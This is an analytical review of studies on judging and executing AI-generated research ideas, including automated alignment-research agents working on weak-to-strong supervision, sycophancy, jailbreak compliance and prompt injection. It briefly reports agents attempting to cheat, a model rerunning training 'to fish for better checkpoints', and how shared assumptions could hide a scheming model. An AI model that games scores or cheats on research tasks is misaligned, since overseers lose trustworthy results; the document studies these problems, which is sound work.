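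Asking a model judge for several verdicts reduces random errors and the effect of the order in which the ideas appear. When Sternlicht and colleagues cut the number of votes from six to two, accuracy on mixed pairs fell by 3 to 10 points. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) also found model judges unstable in tests that included research ideas. But repeating the same prompt can't remove a bias that the prompt creates. When GPT-5.4 was asked simply which idea was novel, its votes tied on 10% of mixed pairs and favored the wrong idea on 49%. A designer should spread the votes across several reasonable wordings, and preferably across different model families.

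A laboratory can also benefit from running some ideas that the judge scored low. If it can run ten of 100 ideas, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with quality, filling two of the ten places at random from the rejected ideas lowers the average expected quality by only about 0.09 standard deviations. But the laboratory can then find out whether the judge rejects a particular kind of good idea. If it runs only the ten highest-scoring ideas, it will never see those mistakes, and the judge's future training data will contain none of them.

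Designers should report disagreement alongside the ranking, including how many verdicts changed with the prompt wording or the judge. An average can hide this disagreement. For example, a sycophancy proposal that ranks third under one prompt and ninetieth under another looks mediocre on average, although one verdict put it among the best. Such a proposal is a good candidate for expert review or a small experiment.

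## What happens when the proposed projects are carried out

Ratings of a proposal are forecasts, and the most direct way to check them is to do the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues did this for 43 proposals from their earlier rating study, 24 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 by human experts.

### Ratings before and after the experiments

Forty-three researchers each named their preferred topics and received a randomly chosen, anonymous proposal on one of them. They had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change experimental details, such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

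| Score (1 to 10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Change | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 | 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 | 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on all four measures, with p-values between 0.001 and 0.025. Their final scores were also lower on all four, but none of these differences was significant when each project counted as one observation. When each review counted as one observation, the human projects scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. That test is less trustworthy because the four or five reviews of the same paper are not independent.

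The AI ideas' scores could fall further than the human ideas' scores without ending up lower, because the AI ideas started ahead. The difference between the two falls is the AI ideas' lead at the start plus the human ideas' lead at the end. For excitement, the AI ideas led by 1.25 points at the start and the human ideas led by 0.59 points at the end. The lead at the start makes up between 58% and 83% of the difference, depending on the measure. The study therefore gives strong evidence that the AI ideas' advantage disappeared, but only weak evidence that they led to worse research. Neither group did well, since an overall score of 4 means rejection from a major conference.

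### What reviewers could see only afterwards

Careless work on the AI ideas doesn't seem to explain the fall. Reviewers gave both groups almost the same scores for code quality and for faithfulness to the original proposal. Participants spent less time on the AI ideas (94 hours compared with 113), but they reported knowing those topics slightly better.

The participants made about three changes per project in both groups. Only in the AI group did they replace proposed human evaluations with automatic ones, which they did for six of the 24 ideas to save time and money. One of these proposals had excited a reviewer because native speakers of several languages would judge the outputs. After a language model replaced them, a reviewer of the finished paper complained that nobody had checked the outputs by hand. Proposals can evidently earn credit for work that is never carried out. Leaving out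 all six projects didn't change the main result.

Si and colleagues attribute more of the fall to what reviewers considered. Reviewers of proposals often assumed the method would work, and some said their score depended on it, whereas reviewers of papers could see whether it had worked. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", turned out to be little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. A sycophancy project could fail in the same way if an elaborate debate between agents did no better than one sentence telling the model to be honest.

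Reviewers of the finished experiments also pointed out missing comparisons and high computing costs, and questioned whether methods would work elsewhere. Reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked these problems. Some of them are faults in the experiments rather than the ideas, but others could have been found without a hundred hours of work. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and another on datasets that lacked the information it needed. A critic with a search tool could have caught both.

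The fall in novelty is harder to explain, because a disappointing result doesn't make a method less new. A working implementation may have helped reviewers recognise an existing method under an unfamiliar name, which would fit the hidden borrowing that Gupta and Pruthi found. The rule that let reviewers count papers published up to December 2024 as existing work is a less likely explanation, because it also applied to the human ideas, whose novelty scores hardly changed.

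### Would the scores have fallen anyway?

High scores tend to fall on a second measurement because luck raised some of them, which also causes the optimizer's curse. Si and colleagues avoided the usual form of this problem by assigning ideas at random within topics instead of picking the ones with the best reviews. But chance could still have favoured one group.

The 24 AI ideas that were carried out had an average effectiveness score of 6.00 before execution, while the full sets of AI proposals in the rating study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all the human proposals. If these differences were pure luck, the AI scores would have fallen by about 0.5 points and the human scores risen by about 0.3, even if nothing else had changed. That would explain at most 43% of the difference between how far the AI and human effectiveness scores fell, 48% for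 the overall score, 34% for excitement and 10% for novelty.

Selection could also have had a less direct effect. Claude or the first author had picked the AI proposals from a large pool by reading them. If misleading features, such as a confident description of an untested mechanism, influenced both this choice and the reviewers, the selection would have favoured proposals that the reviewers overrated. Human writers submitted one idea each, so their proposals had gone through much less selection. The study did not carry out a random sample of ideas from the AI pool, which would have separated this effect from a general weakness of AI ideas.

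The human ideas mainly help estimate how much stricter the second review was. Both groups of ideas went through the same change of reviewers and questions, and the human ideas' overall score fell by 0.63 points while their other scores held steady. Stricter standards for finished papers could therefore explain roughly a third of the fall in the AI ideas' overall score, but almost none of the fall in their excitement or effectiveness scores. This comparison can't rule out the indirect selection effect, because nobody had chosen the human ideas from a pool of thousands.

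In both groups, the first ratings poorly predicted how individual ideas would score after execution. The correlation between overall scores before and after execution was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With so few projects, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about −0.48 to 0.32 and −0.32 to 0.57, so the correlation could still be 0.3, the value used for a weak judge in earlier examples. A laboratory that chose projects by these ratings would have had little reason to trust its ranking, whatever caused the AI ideas' scores to fall.

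### Agents that test their own ideas

The participants in the execution study had to keep the method they received. An agent that runs a whole project can replace its first idea, so a failure may come from the original idea, the experiments or how the agent responded to the results.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. One question was how to decompose and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus processors for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

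The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own early approaches. The agents also handled the narrow engineering work, repairing broken computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without help. The problem was that they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and abandoned the hypotheses when the results were poor. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours, although it had 110 hours left.

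Experiments are also a form of critique, and small ones can be unreliable. If a test has a 30% chance of detecting a real effect, an agent that relies on it will discard a sound hypothesis 70% of the time. These agents began with their most ambitious hypothesis, so rejecting hypotheses too hastily left them with progressively weaker ones.

A separate reviewing agent, which saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The research agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Separating the critic from the generator produced useful objections, but the generator didn't use them to develop a better idea. Kirgis and colleagues saw many of the same failures when they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

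Two questions are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to compare them with. The agents had to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to write up a negative result instead of starting again. Still, the scores were low enough that a modest bias probably didn't decide the outcome.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI that comes closer to separating ideas from execution. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a method for further training a language model. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for slower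 training, and seems to have copied earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Choosing the best experimental result is subject to the optimizer's curse, just as choosing the idea a judge scores highest is. Carrying out a project protects against this only if someone retests the winning version on fresh runs or data.

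Newer models, which had probably encountered the human method in training, still fell short of its published score. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several experiments had negative results. If the model had invented the method itself, a laboratory might have recorded it as a bad idea. Knowing a good idea was not enough, so a lack of ideas can't explain the whole gap between the first two models and the human researchers. This is consistent with the engineering success that Kirgis and colleagues found, because getting code to run is easier than getting a new method to work well. However, the test used only one human method, which had already succeeded, and that is a high standard when many human projects fail.

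Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes a much larger study, in which 900 agents in 35 laboratories produced research that was more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer novel concepts. Reviewers in the earlier rating study had rated the AI's work as more novel, but they were reading proposals, not finished research. The larger study suggests that doing experiments well and coming up with new concepts are separate abilities. It doesn't show whether the agents rarely thought of new concepts or dropped them along the way, as the agents in the two-question study dropped their more ambitious hypotheses.

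Agents do much better when someone else has chosen the problem and the measure of success. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 107 problems from recent papers in leading venues, and the agent improved on the best human result in 86 of them. The average relative improvement was 25.2%. The researchers reran the code to confirm the scores and checked for rule violations. These results are strong evidence that agents can find and implement better methods for a defined task, but the study didn't test whether they can choose a question worth asking.

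Better results don't always require new ideas. The AI company Prime Intellect gave several recent models a research task with constant feedback and no internet access. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none produced a fundamentally new method. The techniques that worked all resembled published ones.

### Results that change the idea

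Carrying out a project can improve an idea as well as test it. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) traced how eight research ideas developed. One project aimed to turn tables into text after training on only a few hundred examples. Its researchers began with a network that could either copy words from the table or generate new ones. They realised that so few examples were enough to learn copying but not to learn to generate language, so they kept the copying part and replaced the other with a pretrained language model. A critic who objected only that the training set was small would not have shown them which part to replace.

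Readers can't always tell from the text alone whether such changes help. In a blind study of 26 pairs, Li and Chen compared the version of an idea that its authors had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it retrieve literature didn't prevent this. Some of those untested rewrites might really have been better. But a critique-revision loop that keeps whichever version reads better could easily replace a method that works with one that only sounds more impressive.

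Feedback from experiments can also narrow the search. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a system used the results of executed ideas to choose what to try next. Within ten rounds, it found a method for further training that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for the standard method, and a recipe that cut an initial training run from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. But the models tended to stop finding improvements early. When the researchers trained the generator on the results, its average idea improved but its best ideas did not, because it converged on simple ones.

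This is the same trade-off as in early critique, where a higher average can come with a smaller spread. It arose here even though the feedback came from real measurements, so there is still reason to keep some runs independent even when criticism is accurate.

### How many ideas to carry out

Carrying out a project exposes errors that neither the generator nor the judge could detect from the text, but doing this for a whole candidate pool would take too much money and time. Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for an average project, excluding computing and reviews. Carrying out the roughly 200 distinct AI ideas on one topic would take about 20,600 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person. Agents work faster, but if each attempt reached the $3,000 limit that Kirgis and colleagues set for model use, 200 attempts would cost $600,000.

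Testing a short list of ideas captures much of the benefit of testing them all. In the earlier example of 100 independent ideas and a judge whose scores correlate at 0.3 with quality, picking the top-scoring idea gains 0.75 standard deviations over an average idea. If the experiments measure quality perfectly, carrying out the judge's top ten and keeping the best gains about 2.0, and carrying out all 100 gains 2.5. Testing ten ideas chosen at random would still gain 1.5, so most of the improvement comes from the experiments rather than the judge's selection.

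Real experiments are less accurate, and spreading a budget over many small ones can be a mistake. If quick tests of ten shortlisted ideas correlate with quality at only 0.5, the gain falls to about 1.3 standard deviations. Testing five ideas thoroughly enough to reach a correlation of 0.8 would gain about 1.5. Simple checks, such as whether the datasets exist and whether someone has already published the method, should therefore come before the short list is final, so that the budget goes to ideas whose remaining uncertainties only experiments can settle.

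## Automated runs of AI safety research

Testing a whole pool of ideas is practical when each experiment takes an hour or two and a program scores the result. Some AI safety problems are like this, and researchers at Anthropic have built agents called automated alignment researchers (AARs) to work on them. The AARs' runs let us compare ideas planned before any experiment with ideas formed while experiments are under way, which ratings of written proposals can't do.

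### Weak-to-strong supervision

People may one day have to supervise models that are more capable than they are. Weak-to-strong supervision imitates this situation by having a small model teach a larger one. The small model labels the training examples, making some mistakes, and the researcher looks for a way to train the larger model so that it ends up better at the task than its teacher. The usual score is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

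PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher),

where the ceiling is the accuracy the student would reach if it learned from correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%, a student that is right 65% of the time has a PGR of 0.25.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The models had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, the best of which reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

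The comparison is somewhat unfair to the humans, who tuned published methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also have their predictions scored on the test data as often as they liked, so the optimizer's curse applies to the 0.97. But luck can't explain most of the gain. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding after the researchers retuned its settings without otherwise changing the method. Even the coding result was twice the human baseline. Another leading method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at coding.

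### Giving each agent a direction

Wen, Qiu and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent received its own deliberately vague starting direction, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or giving some training examples more weight than others. In the other team, the agents chose their own directions. Agents could read their teammates' findings and code, so the agents in neither team generated ideas independently.

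Claude sorted each idea into one of eleven families of methods, and the researchers tracked variety by calculating the Shannon entropy of the families in use at each moment. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. With assigned directions, the entropy stayed higher, and the team improved much faster and reached a better final score. The undirected team still reached a PGR of a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

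The higher entropy is partly a result of the setup, since agents that follow different directions will use different methods. But it does show that the agents kept to their directions even though they could see what was working for the others. The faster progress is more informative, although it comes from only one team of each kind. The directions may also have passed on some of the researchers' knowledge about where to look. Giving every agent in the undirected team the full list of directions would help separate the benefit of that knowledge from the benefit of having agents work in different directions.

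### Ideas generated in advance and ideas formed during experiments

While developing the system, the researchers also tried a version of generating ideas first and judging them later. Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began, and the agents worked from that pool. These agents made much less progress than agents that started with a vague direction and formed their ideas as they went.

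Wen, Qiu and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the pool of ideas was heavily skewed toward a few approaches, again including self-training. Further rounds of sampling, checking and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it. The second is that many ideas sounded principled but failed in practice. Agents that had committed to these ideas wasted computing time they could have redirected after the first bad results.

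This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing deferral on a safety problem, but the evidence is preliminary because it comes from development logs. The researchers describe a consistent pattern across many runs, which they did not validate at full scale. They don't report scores for it or the number of ideas in the pool. The two arrangements also differed in specificity as well as timing, since one gave the agents specific ideas and the other gave them vague directions. A controlled comparison would start both groups from the same ideas and let only one group revise or drop them in response to results.

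The result also provides little evidence about verbal criticism. The successful agents got their early feedback from experiments, while debate, a form of verbal criticism, was part of the attempt to rescue the pool. The logs therefore support early testing over a long planning stage, but they don't show that a critic should comment on every idea as soon as the generator writes it.

A made-up example shows how much early testing could matter. Suppose one idea in ten works, a full test takes ten hours, and an agent has 100 hours. If it fully tests every idea, it gets through ten and finds one that works on average. If a one-hour check first rejects 80% of the bad ideas and none of the good ones, the agent spends an average of 3.8 hours per idea, gets through about 26, and finds 2.6 that work. But if the check also rejects 70% of the good ideas, the agent finds only about one, roughly the same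 as with no check. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied seem to have had this problem, since they dropped ambitious hypotheses after small, unreliable tests.

Experiments can also show why an idea failed. Wen, Qiu and colleagues contrast their agents with evolutionary search, which keeps and modifies ideas according to their scores alone. Such a search may abandon a good idea if a badly chosen setting makes training unstable. An agent that reads the training logs can find the problem, fix it and try again. In this case the generator benefits from detailed criticism, because it can then tell whether the idea or its implementation was at fault.

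The researchers write that many directions they had expected to fail succeeded when agents tried them. If they had judged the ideas by reading them and removed those directions in advance, nobody would have discovered that the expectations were wrong.

### Ten alignment failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each problem, four agents first wrote a shared survey of the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. At every step, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, ranked a few candidate methods, wrote up its top choice, and used it to train the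 model for about half an hour. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. Its overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closes 50%, 50% and 4% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 22%, although the ordinary average is 35%. A method that closes none of the gap on even one benchmark scores zero.

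According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In this study and the one on weak-to-strong supervision, agents sometimes tried to cheat, and the researchers excluded the attempts they detected.

In the agents' research on sycophancy, about 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on published work. In their research on power seeking, 95% of the methods trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. On average over the ten problems, the variety of ideas stayed roughly flat or declined slightly during a run while the best score kept rising. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude from this that how widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they did.

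They also note that a run typically reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its attempts, which they describe as the exploratory phase. That timing is weak evidence that exploration caused the gains. If 160 methods had scores drawn at random from one normal distribution centred on the untrained model's score, the best of the first 40 would be expected to reach about 81% of the best of all 160, even if the search never changed.

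### Starting from human ideas

Chen, Wen and Kirchner then asked whether agents do better when an experienced researcher chooses the starting point. They collected 30 ideas from 28 people, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety research and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. In 30 new runs, the agents had to implement one of these ideas faithfully before improving it or moving on to something else. In another 30 runs, the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well.

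This shows only that, on these problems, a human's choice of direction added little to the literature that the agents in both groups read. People had written that literature, so the result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. When the researchers tested the human ideas as submitted, the agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven problems for which people had proposed any. But the people had one attempt without feedback, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

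A smaller experiment is more relevant to diversity. Teams of five agents worked on jailbreaks with no human idea, one shared human idea, or a different human idea for each agent, with seven runs of each arrangement. Teams given five different ideas started with more varied methods, with an entropy of 1.9 bits (about 3.7 effective method families) compared with 1.5 bits (about 2.8) for teams given one shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, or four per agent, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were down to about 1.3 effective families. Their scores were also similar, with the teams that had no human idea slightly ahead.

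### A critic that asks for novelty

Most systems that criticise ideas early push proposals toward what is feasible or well supported. Chen, Wen and Kirchner instead tried a critic that favoured surprising methods. On sycophancy and power seeking, an agent could train a model only after a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 with web search, had rated its method sufficiently surprising. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked.

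The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, compared with 36 and 41 for the human ideas. Part of this rise is circular, because Sonnet 5 was also one of the three models that gave the final novelty scores. On the benchmarks, the filtered search did better than the ordinary one for sycophancy and equally well for power seeking, so the added novelty didn't reduce performance.

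Behavioural audits, in which one model invents scenarios and converses with the trained model to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge scores the result, gave mixed results. The novel method for power seeking was much safer than the ordinary one, but the novel method for sycophancy was less safe than its ordinary counterpart and only slightly better than no training. One filtered run per problem is too few to tell which result is typical. Still, the experiment shows that early judgement doesn't have to pull ideas toward the familiar, since its effect depends on what the judge rewards.

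### Working without the others' results

The same study also tested keeping the agents apart. On sycophancy, the researchers removed the forum and leaderboard so that the five agents couldn't see each other's results. They also tried removing internet access, with and without a literature survey prepared in advance. The table shows the best score within the first 150 scored methods.

| What the agents could use | Share of the gap closed |
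|---|---|
| Shared results, literature survey and internet | 23.3% |
| Literature survey and internet, but no shared results | 17.1% |
| Shared results only | 20.7% |
| Shared results and a prepared survey, but no internet | 29.4% |

Removing the shared results seemed to lower the score by about six points, and removing the survey seemed to lower it by about nine when neither team had internet access. But each row of the table is a single run, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that repeated runs of the same arrangement differ by more than these gaps. Agents without internet access also scored six points higher than agents with everything, which is hard to explain and is another reason to doubt the differences. At most, we can say that isolation showed no benefit in these runs. Agents that can't see each other's results may explore more widely, but they also repeat each other's failures.

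### Why the two studies may disagree about diversity

Assigned directions kept ideas varied and sped up progress on weak-to-strong supervision, while variety made no visible difference on the ten alignment failures. These results disagree partly because the studies made different comparisons. Wen, Qiu and colleagues changed how the agents started on one problem. The later study's conclusion about the ten problems is based on tracking variety and the best score so far during each run. That score can never fall, so it could rise while variety stayed flat even if a more varied team would have done better.

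The problems also differed in how much there was to gain from exploration. Existing methods for weak-to-strong supervision scored at most 0.23 with human tuning, so a team that concentrated on self-training could miss something much better. For sycophancy and jailbreaks, the literature already contained methods that worked reasonably well, and all five agents read the same survey of it. Converging on one of those methods would be a smaller loss.

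Agents shared their results in both studies, but the later system probably led them to converge more strongly on similar methods. In that system, each step began in a fresh session where the agent read a leaderboard ranked by score and could copy the leading method's code. An agent that keeps returning to the leading method will tend to make small changes to it.

The form of the starting point may also matter. A vague direction such as "use interpretability tools" leaves an agent many ideas to try, while a complete human proposal can be implemented and improved in a few attempts. After that, the agents were free to switch to whichever approach was leading. Since the five proposals created variety for only about 20 methods, the experiment can't show what lasting variety would have done. A better test would assign vague directions on the jailbreak problem, make agents keep to them throughout,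 and repeat the run several times.

Another result from the later study suggests how both findings could be true. The researchers limited some sycophancy agents to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, but let them build the examples however they liked. These agents proposed more methods than any other group but never closed more than 4.5% of the gap. Allowing one additional kind of training objective raised the best score to 18.7%, and unrestricted agents reached 26.4%. These were also single runs, but the differences are large. It seems that a search must include the right family of methods at some point, and that variety matters much less once the agents have found it. If so, assigning directions would help most when nobody knows which family is right.

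### Gains that did not carry over

An automatic score can be a poor guide to what a laboratory wants. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried one of the agents' ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The idea uses the strong model's own preferences to estimate which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong. The improvement was 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

The test had several limitations. Anthropic's overview describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78, well below the best method's 0.97. The researchers tried only this idea at that scale, and they suspect that their measure of the strong model's preferences was too crude. They still conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

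Chen, Wen and Kirchner found the same weakness when they gave agents a single benchmark to improve on. On one benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap. On two related benchmarks that the agents hadn't optimised for, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%. Using several benchmarks helped, but it didn't make small differences in score meaningful. In audits for deception, a method from the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner, with harm scores of 5.4 and 5.7 out of 10. A laboratory could therefore shortlist several high-scoring methods and use a different test to choose between them.

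Searching directly on the target model may avoid some of the problem. In the later study, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best attempt closed 65% of the gap on a behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent had used the same audit to choose among its attempts, and the audit covered only the ten failures in the study.

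### Problems without a trusted score

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much of alignment research has no score of this kind. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong, such as deciding whether an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model is evidence about a much more capable one. They also count choosing which research directions to pursue as one of these tasks, so selecting among proposals is one too.

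The case for generating many ideas is weaker without a trusted score. Anthropic suggests that the volume of experiments might compensate for a lack of research taste. This is plausible when the rare success shows up in a measurement. If a judge has to identify it instead, volume helps only to the extent that the judge's scores track quality. More output also leaves human reviewers less time for each piece of work.

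Criticism can also become less useful. Bowkis and colleagues point out that training agents on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. A human critic would then find fewer faults in the agents' work, whether or not the work had become more correct. Bowkis and colleagues expect better procedures for human judgement, including the Delphi method, to help but not to be enough.

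In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith is more optimistic about at least part of the field, arguing that much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues reply that much of that record comes from repeatedly correcting mistakes, and that wrongly judging a powerful system to be safe could cause a catastrophe before anyone corrects the error. The two positions are compatible for modest projects such as reducing sycophancy in a small model, where a wrong conclusion does little harm and researchers can repeat the experiment.

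### Safety researchers as judges

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten safety researchers rate 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 45 research questions, the system wrote 80 ideas before judging them. It then had a model cut them to 20 and chose three to polish, favouring ideas that resembled proposals by full-time researchers.

Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed it in pairs and scored it again. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, 3 meant the level of a junior research fellow, and 5 meant the level of an experienced full-time researcher. Of the 1,071 scores, 49% were a 1 or a 2, 37% were a 3, and 14% were a 4 or a 5. Only 20 were a 5. The researchers rated no human proposals, so these figures depend on what they imagined a fellow or a full-time researcher would write.

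Before discussion, researchers from different pairs agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, barely more than chance. If that figure is right, their scores correlate at about 0.09. If each score is a mixture of a shared standard and independent error, one researcher's score correlates with the shared standard at about 0.3, which matches the weak judge in the earlier examples. The shared standard may also be a poor guide to which projects succeed.

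Baig and colleagues emphasise that agreement rose to 68% after discussion when a researcher reported strong confidence, but across all confidence levels it fell slightly, to 49%. Discussion may help people who know the topic, or researchers may have felt more confident after discussing easier cases. In the transcripts, some disagreements had mundane causes, such as one person misreading the proposal (17%), while others came from different expectations about how a technique or a future model would behave (23%). Experiments could settle many of these disagreements about expected behaviour, though more discussion might not settle them.

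The researchers built their benchmark from 92 pairs with a confident and clear preference, and estimate that human experts would agree with 77% of these labels. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of them, and the other models were close to chance. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about four of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. The same-question pairs matter most for choosing from a pool. The models seemed to favor proposals that answered the question closely, although their instructions told them not to. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on these same-question pairs by 17 points. A designer could easily try this, but 18 pairs are too few to establish whether it helps.

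A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The people had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time and evidence, but the conditions are realistic for screening a large pool, because nobody can spend a day on each of a thousand proposals.

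### Combining evidence from many agents

Even when each project is sound, someone has to decide what the projects show together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model is not scheming (pursuing a hidden objective). If the papers share a mistaken assumption, treating them as independent can make the model look far safer than it is.

A false assumption shared by several papers can greatly weaken their combined evidence. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming is 50% before anyone reads the papers, and each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. Ten independent reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten papers rely on the same false assumption, which would make a reassuring result just as likely from a scheming model as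 from a safe one, the same results reduce the chance of scheming only to about 9%.

Agents that run on the same model are likely to share assumptions, and keeping their runs separate doesn't remove those assumptions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing a technique from safety engineering, in which assessors draw a network showing which conclusions depend on which assumptions. This can help them correct for a shared method or dataset they know about, but not for an assumption that neither they nor the agents have noticed.
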